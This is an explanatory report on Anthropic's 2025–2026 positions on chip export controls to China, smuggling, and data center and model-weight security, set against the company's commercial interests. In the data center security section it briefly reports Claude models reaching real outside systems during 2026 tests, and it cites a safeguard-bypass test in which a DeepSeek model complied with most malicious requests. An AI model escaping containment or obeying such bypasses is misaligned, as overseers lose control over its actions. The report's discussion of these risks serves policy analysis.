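# Anthropic's public positions on compute oversight, export rules and data center security

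## What Anthropic has said, and where governments can control AI computing

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. In 2025 and 2026, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published documents on how governments, especially the US government, should treat the computing power behind advanced AI. The documents cover which countries may buy the chips, how closely AI companies must guard the data centers that house them, and what officials may demand of a company that uses them to build a very capable model. They include company positions and essays from Amodei's own website.

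### Compute and the scaling laws

In the AI industry, *compute* means the computing power that developers use to train and run their models. It comes from specialized chips and is commonly measured against the H100, a data center chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Anthropic (2025) estimated in a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) that an order of 1,700 H100s would cost about $40 million, or about $23,500 each.

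In a *training run*, thousands of such chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. The model itself is the resulting file of numbers, called the *model weights*. A thief who copies the file still needs enough chips to run the model but avoids the far larger expense of training it.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 start at 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of these operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, 1,700 H100s, worth $40 million, would reach the threshold in about 170 days.

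Anthropic treats compute as the decisive input because of the *scaling laws*, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and training compute increase. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a letter to the Commerce Department, Anthropic said its views on export controls came from its belief in these laws. It added that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, a 350-millionfold increase over 13 years. It cited a 2020 paper on the laws, co-written by several people who later founded Anthropic, including Amodei.

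The scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds chips. They leave open whether a rival with fewer chips could catch up through better methods, so they do not by themselves make compute decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that better methods come from experiments, which use compute, so the developer with more chips also finds more of the improvements. That is plausible, but Anthropic conceded a month later, in its June proposals, that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

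Governments have their own practical reason to start with compute, because it is easier to count and restrict than researchers' ideas. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the advanced ones, and a large cluster needs an enormous amount of electricity.

### Four points of control

A government can intervene when a chip leaves the factory, when a buyer installs it in a data center, when a developer uses it to train a model, or when the developer releases the model.

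Governments usually control chip sales through export licenses. A seller must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, before it ships advanced chips to certain countries. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the license requirement to the whole world, but the department announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip sales. The weakness of these controls is that they apply to shipments. As Anthropic pointed out in its paper on China, US export law does not cover a Chinese company that uses American chips over the internet, for instance in a data center in Southeast Asia.

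Data centers are harder to hide than shipments of chips. Anthropic told OSTP that by 2027, training a single frontier model (one of the most capable models) would take networked clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Governments already regulate these sites as buildings and as consumers of power, and more rules may follow. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) describes lawmakers weighing new costs and restrictions for data centers alongside faster construction of energy infrastructure. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts, about a hundredth of the power in Anthropic's projection, to report their environmental footprint every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). However, officials would learn little from these reports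 about what the chips compute.

A government could regulate individual training runs, regardless of who owns the data center. It could require notice of any run above a set number of FLOP, demand a risk assessment before the run starts, or forbid the run. Training runs are hard to identify from outside because a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and a developer can spread one run over several sites. Officials therefore depend on what the developer or the data center's operator tells them, unless they have inspectors or monitoring equipment inside.

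Release is the last stage, when the developer sells access to the model or publishes its weights for anyone to download. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his template, arguing that a frontier model, like an airliner, should have to pass technical tests and that the government should be able to block it if it fails. Blocking release does not help if a spy has already copied the model's weights, or if the model does harm inside the company that built it. Once a developer has published weights, no regulator can recall every copy.

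A *facility license* is a government permit that the operator of a large AI data center must hold to run it. It is the strongest form of control at the data center. The government could attach conditions to the permit, such as security measures or inspections, and withdraw it if the operator broke them. An operator without a permit could not run the site, even if its customers planned to train only harmless models. The duty would fall on the operator, which is often not the developer. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, so a facility license would bind its landlords and cloud suppliers first and reach Anthropic through its contracts with them.

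At each of the four points, a government can require *visibility*, which means a company must tell the government what it is doing, or *authorization*, which means the company must wait for the government's approval. The Barragán bill is an example of visibility, and a facility license would be an example of authorization. The Diffusion Rule based its requirements on quantity. A buyer in a country that was neither a close ally nor under an arms embargo ("Tier 2") could have ordered fewer than 1,700 H100s without review, but would have needed the government's permission for a larger order. A government that has only visibility may learn of a danger and have no legal means to stop it. Authorization provides those means, but it also lets the government hold up a company for reasons unrelated to danger, which is why Amodei wants safeguards against political favoritism written into any power to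 block a model.

Anthropic asks the government to require authorization for chip exports and, since June 2026, for the release of the most capable models. It asked OSTP for federal security standards for data centers' computing clusters, but also for faster and less burdensome permitting of new construction.

### The documents

Anthropic asked for more over these two years. Amodei explains that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long limited themselves to measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls, because nothing more seemed achievable. He says this changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which proved able to find serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Two months later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for binding rules on large developers. Axios'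 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the framework and Amodei's essay together on June 10. Anthropic's short summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has the same title as the essay.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed at the end of November with five principles for legislation.

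| Date | Document | Whose position | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, 2025 | Submission to OSTP on the AI Action Plan | Anthropic, company position | Tighter chip exports, government testing of models, safer laboratories, more electricity |
| April 29, 2025 | Comment on the Diffusion Rule | Anthropic, company position | Keep the rule and strengthen it |
| May 14, 2026 | 2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership | Anthropic, company position | Close the routes by which Chinese laboratories obtain US chips and copy US models |
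| June 10, 2026 | Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic, company position | Mandatory testing and disclosure, with government power to block deployment |
| June 10, 2026 | Policy on the AI Exponential | Amodei, own essay | Regulate frontier AI on the pattern of aviation |
| September 12, 2026 | We Must Pace the Frontier | Amodei, own essay | Slow the growth of capabilities, with outside evaluators inside each company |
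| November 30, 2026 | We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2 | Amodei, own essay | Legislation on five principles, including limits on the pace of progress |

Amodei's positions are sometimes hard to separate from Anthropic's. For example, he used the September essay to commit the company to admitting outside evaluators. The places where he goes further than the company's papers still matter. The June framework would let an agency block the *deployment* of a model. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wrote in November that the government should also be able to block frontier *training* inside a company. This would move authorization back from a model's release to its training run.

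### The forecast of "powerful AI"

Both 2025 submissions rely on a forecast that "powerful AI", which Amodei also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines. It could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, from video to mouse and keyboard. It could reason on its own through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a capable employee would. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

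"As soon as" refers to the early end of a range. Elsewhere in the April comment, Anthropic wrote that these capabilities could be 18 to 36 months away, or between October 2026 and April 2028. The late end of the range has stayed roughly the same in later statements. In May 2026 the company expected "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028, and in June Amodei thought that another year or two of scaling would probably produce powerful AI, which puts it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. By the end of November he was writing that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". This fits the forecast, but the definition is stricter because it requires all four properties in one system.

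Much of the case for acting quickly depends on when powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic told the Commerce Department that the first nation to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that the time for export controls was therefore "now—not later". If powerful AI is two years away, the controls have to hold for only two years, and Chinese chipmakers have little time to catch up. Over fifteen years, the same controls would give those chipmakers a home market without American competitors and plenty of time to learn.

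### Anthropic's commercial interests

Anthropic has money at stake in almost all of these questions. Its S-1, the registration document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, shows that it buys compute on a very large scale. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that sum from the filing, along with a plan for the company to set up its own data centers. A November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

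So far Anthropic has mostly rented its computing capacity. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed some $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Its customers have made no similar commitment, and Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Anthropic is also starting to build. On its policy page, *Policy*, the company puts its investment in new American computing infrastructure at $50 billion and says it is exploring sites in other democracies.

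Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories that export controls are meant to hold back, so the controls would weaken its competitors. It accuses those laboratories of training their models on the outputs of stronger American models, including its own, a practice called *distillation*. Export controls might also make chips easier for Anthropic to get. It wrote in 2025 that a chip shortage was constraining American laboratories, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China would be available to other buyers.

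A facility license would work against Anthropic's commercial interests. The company has $70.7 billion of obligations due within a year, which gives it good reason to oppose a permit that could leave a finished data center idle and to want construction permits quickly. The June framework would have a more mixed effect. It would bind Anthropic, because it covers large-model developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. But Anthropic already submits its models to government institutes for testing before release, so it would have less to change than a competitor that does not.

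The call for a slower pace has drawn suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve the company they are supposed to restrain. According to Stanton, he wrote in the November essay that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

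## Export rules and the case for keeping advanced chips from China

Anthropic's most detailed statement on chip exports is its April 2025 comment on the Diffusion Rule, sent about two weeks before companies were due to start complying. The Trump administration dropped the rule before that date. Anthropic kept making the same argument, and by December 2026 the government had adopted some of what the company had asked for.

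### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Diffusion Rule required licenses worldwide but made exemptions that depended largely on the buyer's country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, where buyers faced almost no limits. Tier 3 was China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which stayed under tight restrictions. Tier 2 was every other country, including NATO members such as Poland.

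Tier 2 countries could import chips by several routes. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave most of the limits as numbers of advanced chips.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small-purchase exemption | Any buyer without a parent company in an embargoed country | About 1,700 chips, with no license |
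| Ordinary license | Buyers without special status | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| National authorization | Approved companies from outside the embargoed countries | 320,000 chips over two years |
| Universal authorization | Approved companies from Tier 1 countries | 7 percent of the company's chips in any one country |

The two authorizations were for companies that build data centers abroad. Applicants had to meet security requirements covering staff, suppliers, ownership and computer networks (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). In return, their chips did not count toward the host country's cap. A company with universal authorization also had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in Tier 1 countries (Mince, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence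 “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025).

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. It covered private weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June 2026 proposals. American and other Tier 1 companies could still move such weights to any country not under an arms embargo. Officials would normally refuse a license for other exports of these weights.

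### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that any pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Its example was the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the government restricted the chip in April 2025. They had already received about a million in 2024.

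Few large AI companies took this side. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI criticized the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*.

Anthropic had already made several of its requests in the March submission to OSTP. It wanted to lower the amount that Tier 2 buyers could purchase without a license and to give BIS more money to enforce the rules. It also wanted any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Under the Diffusion Rule, such agreements were optional, and a government that signed one got a higher cap on chips.

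In its April comment, Anthropic added that Tier 2 countries with secure data centers should be able to move up a tier or obtain more chips, and that the agreements with high-risk countries should also address Chinese companies' remote use of chips. It dropped its March request to restrict the H20 because the administration had just restricted that chip.

### The 1,700-chip exemption

Anthropic objected that smugglers could exploit the license-free purchase. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company's summary of its comment, said that people could "make multiple purchases just under this limit". This was wrong for a single buyer. The White House fact sheet describes the limit as applying to "chip orders", but both law firm accounts say that it applied to each final recipient per calendar year, so all of a company's shipments in a year would count toward the same total.

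A smuggler with several companies could still abuse the exemption. Ten front companies in Tier 2 countries, each buying just under 1,700 H100s a year, could together obtain almost 17,000 chips annually for about $400 million. None of the purchases would need a license or count toward a country's cap. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days.

A lower limit would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it. If BIS had halved the limit, the smuggler would have needed twenty companies, and Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies. Halving it would also have sent more purchases by universities and hospitals to review, and these were the buyers the White House had in mind. Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off and left the number to the End-User Review Committee, a four-member government body. Checking who owns the buyer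 would address the use of shell companies more directly.

### Does capability depend on compute?

Anthropic's wider case for export controls holds only if AI capability depends on compute, China cannot soon make enough chips of its own, the United States can enforce its controls, and a lead for democracies makes AI safer.

In its April comment, Anthropic's main evidence for the link between compute and capability was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint and estimated that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get equal results. Anthropic also cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold each year and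 Chinese laboratories threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute nearly triples every two years.

The obvious objection is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the controls. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have both released strong systems. Anthropic's May 2026 paper described the American lead only as "at least several months". If compute were as decisive as Anthropic believes, a compute gap that has been widening since 2021 should have produced a longer lead.

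Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories have kept up by getting around the controls: smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and copying American models through distillation. To distill a model, a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company and collects the model's answers. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and American laboratories to be able to share information about these attacks.

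This reply may well be right, but it makes the premise hard to test, because Anthropic can attribute a weak Chinese model to the controls and a strong one to evasion. Distillation also counts against relying on chip controls alone, since Anthropic says it yields nearly equal capability "at a fraction of the cost". The company answers that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so fewer chips would mean less copying, but it does not say how much compute is needed.

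### Can China make its own chips?

Anthropic's strongest figures are about Chinese chip production. The May 2026 paper cites an estimate, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly.

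The April 2025 comment had put more weight on efficiency, calculating that Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200. This gap matters less than the production figures because China can make up for inefficient chips with more electricity. Anthropic's 2026 paper counts abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths.

Critics say export controls will help Huawei grow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in 2025 that Huawei was already stepping in where American companies withdrew, and was building AI data centers in third countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, objected to the Diffusion Rule on similar grounds, saying its caps would push Tier 2 buyers toward foreign suppliers even if those suppliers' chips were worse.

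Anthropic answers that China's drive for self-sufficiency began years before the controls and would continue without them, citing the Made in China 2025 program and the large state investment funds. This is persuasive about Beijing's intentions but less so about Chinese customers, because a company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, and Huawei needs those sales to improve.

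The 4 and 2 percent estimates are also ratios. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year, Huawei's share could fall by half even as its own production rose by 50 percent. The ratio is the relevant measure for Anthropic's aim of keeping a lead. The absolute number of chips, which can rise every year, matters more if the concern is that China might build a dangerous model at all.

### Can the United States enforce the controls?

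Some of Anthropic's early evidence on smuggling was poor. The April comment described a "major smuggling operation" in which a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China. That is about $226 per chip, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, which Anthropic cited, explains that the chips were analog-to-digital converters, restricted because of their possible use in weapons. Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* gives a higher count of 96,000 chips, worth 13.9 billion won, which implies an even lower price per chip.

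Anthropic also wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that Nvidia publicly dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest.

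Both incidents were real. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traces them to a woman caught with about 200 processors in 2022 and two men caught with graphics chips and lobsters in 2023. The woman was carrying Intel processors for ordinary computers, as the title of the source in Anthropic's footnote shows. Nvidia reasonably objected that nobody moves heavy AI servers this way.

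Later cases are much stronger evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had smuggled about $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China, according to The Washington Times (2025). At the price Anthropic gives for an H100, that would be about 6,800 chips. In the case Anthropic cited in May 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

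Huang's position has become harder to defend. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reported that in May 2025 he saw no evidence that AI chips were reaching China illegally. By December 2026 he was telling Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on his testimony, put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

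Evidence that chips are being smuggled into China weakens the claim that the controls work. Anthropic responds that controls work only if they are properly enforced, and it has repeatedly asked for more enforcement funding. In 2025 the administration instead cut the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by 10.5 percent. Even when some chips get through, the controls can do some good, since a laboratory that depends on smugglers pays more and cannot count on its next delivery.

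The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models through remote access to chips. This access was legal, so more inspectors could not have stopped it without a change in the rules. Chip controls also don't stop spies from stealing the weights of a finished American model.

### Would a lead for democracies make AI safer?

Anthropic's May 2026 paper argues that closing these routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It counts a Chinese lead among the greatest threats to a safe transition to powerful AI, and warns that the Chinese government could shape the rules for the technology and automate surveillance and repression, which have so far depended on human enforcers. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic did, the paper argues, the Chinese government could have used it first to find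 weaknesses in American infrastructure. The paper adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

The paper also cites evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care with safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

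These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they do not show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with one another. A longer lead would improve safety only if they used the time for it, which is why Amodei's September 2026 essay called for both export controls and a slower pace.

Beijing saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes China's commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) attributes the government's response to the foreign ministry instead. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that slowing AI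 will eventually require China's cooperation while wanting to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Anthropic's reply to Xiang's point, in the May paper, is that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A weaker party has more reason to make concessions, but it also has reason to suspect that any agreement would make its inferior position permanent. The ministry's response suggests that Beijing already thinks so. Xiao's point about competition is true, but it does not settle whether the controls are a good idea.

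### Policy since May 2025

The government rejected Anthropic's main request within two weeks. On May 13, 2025, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. A final rule on the subject did not reach White House review until late February 2026, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

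In July 2025, the administration reversed its restrictions on selling the H20 chip to China. Anthropic objected in its response to the government's AI Action Plan. It conceded that Huawei had chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said none had the same memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. Bandwidth limits how much computation a model can use while it answers a question, and the newest reasoning models improve when they use more. Anthropic concluded that selling the H20 would give China a chip it could not make itself.

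The administration then made it possible to export the H200, a much stronger chip, to China. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS decides on applications case by case. An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. Anthropic's May paper listed looser chip controls among the causes of its worse scenario for 2028, in which China nearly catches up. Stan reports that in September Amodei called for an end to sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and for tougher action against smuggling and remote access.

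A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses remote access by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. This brings back part of the Diffusion Rule for those five countries. Front companies remain a problem because data center operators have to find out who really owns their customers.

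The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. In June, BIS had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's own models, a step that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called unprecedented in its reach. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

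Congress is close to going further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export measures to the annual defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts chip sales; the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as an escalation in the rivalry with China. On December 3 Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

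Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join the defense package. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package. For at least 18 months, the OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which is one generation ahead of the H200. The US government still allows H200 sales case by case, so Amodei will not have everything he asked for even if the bill passes.

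## Security of data centers and AI laboratories

Export controls keep chips away from China, but a spy who copies a model's weights gets the model without importing the chips used to train it. In its March 2025 submission to OSTP, Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "significantly harm the entire export control regime". It added that the controls give countries that cannot buy the chips more reason to steal models trained on them.

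A rival can get much of a model's capability through distillation, without a break-in, but distillation requires access to the model's answers. Only selected partners had that access to Claude Mythos Preview, so a rival who wanted its abilities early would have had more reason to steal it. Someone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. A stolen copy would, however, fall behind as American companies trained better models.

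People use "data center security" for three problems. The first is theft of the model weights by outsiders or employees. The second is jurisdiction, or which government's police and courts can enter the building, seize the hardware or give orders to the operator. The third is keeping the models from breaking out of the systems they run on or sabotaging them, which is called containment. A site in a hostile country is exposed to that country's government even if it is well guarded, and a site in Texas may still be vulnerable to theft. In 2026 Claude models reached real outside systems during tests, which neither guards nor encrypted weights would have prevented.

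### The requests of March 2025

Anthropic made eight security requests to OSTP, several of them about intelligence. It wanted classified and unclassified channels through which laboratories and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats. The channels would be modeled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in critical industries pool reports of attacks. Officials can share classified information only with people who hold security clearances, so Anthropic also asked for faster clearances for industry staff. It wanted laboratories to help the agencies and their Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) monitor adversaries' AI capabilities, and the government to make those capabilities a top intelligence priority.

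Anthropic asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for industry, to develop new cyber and physical security standards for the clusters that train and run models. These standards could specify who may enter the server hall, how to separate the cluster from the office network and how to check equipment for tampering.

It also asked NIST for standards on *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted even while a computer is processing it. Computers normally encrypt files in storage but decrypt them for use, so anyone who controls the machine may be able to read the weights from its memory. In confidential computing, the chip sets aside a protected area and encrypts whatever leaves it, so a technician who tapped the server's memory would find scrambled data. The chip also sends the developer proof that it is running approved software,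 and the developer releases the key to the weights only after receiving that proof. This is especially useful to a company that runs its models on rented machines, like Anthropic. However, the developer has to trust the chipmaker's design, and an employee with permission to use the model can still misuse it.

NIST cannot force private companies to follow its standards. Anthropic proposed incentives, mainly security requirements that companies would have to meet to supply AI systems to the federal government. A company without government customers could ignore these requirements, even if its models were just as attractive to thieves.

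The remaining request was for the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security "highly agentic models", which carry out long tasks on their own, might need. It was the only one of the eight requests that dealt directly with containment.

None of the eight would have created a general legal duty to protect model weights. Anthropic went further on testing, writing in the same submission that the government should require it if evidence showed critical national security risks. Starting with standards was practical, because a law has to define what it requires. But voluntary standards were a mild response to the theft of model weights, which Anthropic thought could undermine the whole system of export controls.

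### The mandatory program of June 2026

Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework would require each large developer it covers to maintain a security program for its model weights, its training and inference infrastructure, its partners' access and its internal development processes. The program would have to withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders. Developers would describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documentation on request.

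Developers would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a company's defenses to find weaknesses. They would tell the agency which categories of weakness the testers had found and how far the repairs had progressed. Officials would therefore depend on the companies' own tests, at least at first, though Anthropic supports trials of tests run by or with the government "as the field matures". A developer that discovered a theft of model weights would have 15 days to report it, which is long enough for the thief to get the model running.

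The framework sets no fixed level of security. It requires protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which leaves each developer to decide what is enough. A fixed level could soon become outdated, but without one the agency would struggle to prove that a company had done too little. No one would inspect a site before it opened, so a developer could load its weights and begin training before an official had seen the building.

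A data center owner that does not develop models would have no duties under the framework. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will own new US data centers that Anthropic rents. The framework would affect these owners only through their contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic says its contracts require vendors that host its infrastructure to maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. Such terms can be strict, but a tenant that badly needs computing power may be slow to leave if an owner breaks them.

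The framework would require developers to test for loss of control. It lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down runaway systems only as a promising direction for further work.

### Building in the United States and abroad

Anthropic argued that the United States needed more electricity to keep AI development within its jurisdiction. It forecast that a single frontier training run would need five gigawatts by 2027, and asked OSTP to consider a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. It argued that developers might move abroad if American power ran short, and that some authoritarian governments were already offering them cheap energy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly described Middle Eastern countries courting AI companies with abundant power and money from their sovereign wealth funds.

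Anthropic warned that moving models to such countries could expose them to theft and let foreign powers disrupt or coerce their owners. Encryption would help protect against theft, but a host government could still cut off the electricity or order the staff out of the building.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) forecast that a single training run would need two gigawatts of power in 2027 and five in 2028. It estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, including 20 to 25 for frontier training. In a statement on electricity prices months later, Anthropic dropped the dates, writing that a training run would "soon" need gigawatts and the industry 50 gigawatts "over the next several years".

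Even the lower figures would require a lot of construction. Anthropic calculated that a gigawatt-scale site would need its preconstruction approvals by 2026 to operate by 2028, because building could take two years. It noted that China had added more than 400 gigawatts to its grid in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States. It proposed leasing land belonging to the Defense and Energy departments, where developers could avoid state and local zoning. The approvals that Anthropic wanted to speed up concern land, the environment and the electricity grid, and do not cover a site's ability to protect a model.

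Anthropic has since looked for sites in other democracies. The Decoder reported that it has advertised for data center contract specialists in London and Sydney. According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, internal government emails showed that Anthropic was interested in up to five gigawatts of capacity in the Australian state of New South Wales, about three times that of all Australia's data centers. The centre's Olivia Shen pointed to Australia's land, renewable energy and stable democracy, and to local opposition to data centers in the United States.

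Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* that Anthropic has signed its first Australian lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus near Brisbane that should begin operating in 2027. At full size, the campus would have slightly more power than Anthropic had predicted a frontier training run would need in 2027.

This is consistent with the warning about authoritarian governments, since Australia is a democracy and a Five Eyes member. It is less consistent with *Build AI in America*, in which Anthropic worried that moving infrastructure offshore would let other countries lead. The duties in the June framework fall on the developer, so they could cover Anthropic's work in Brisbane, but enforcing them would be harder because American officials would need Australia's cooperation to inspect the site.

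### Anthropic's own security commitments

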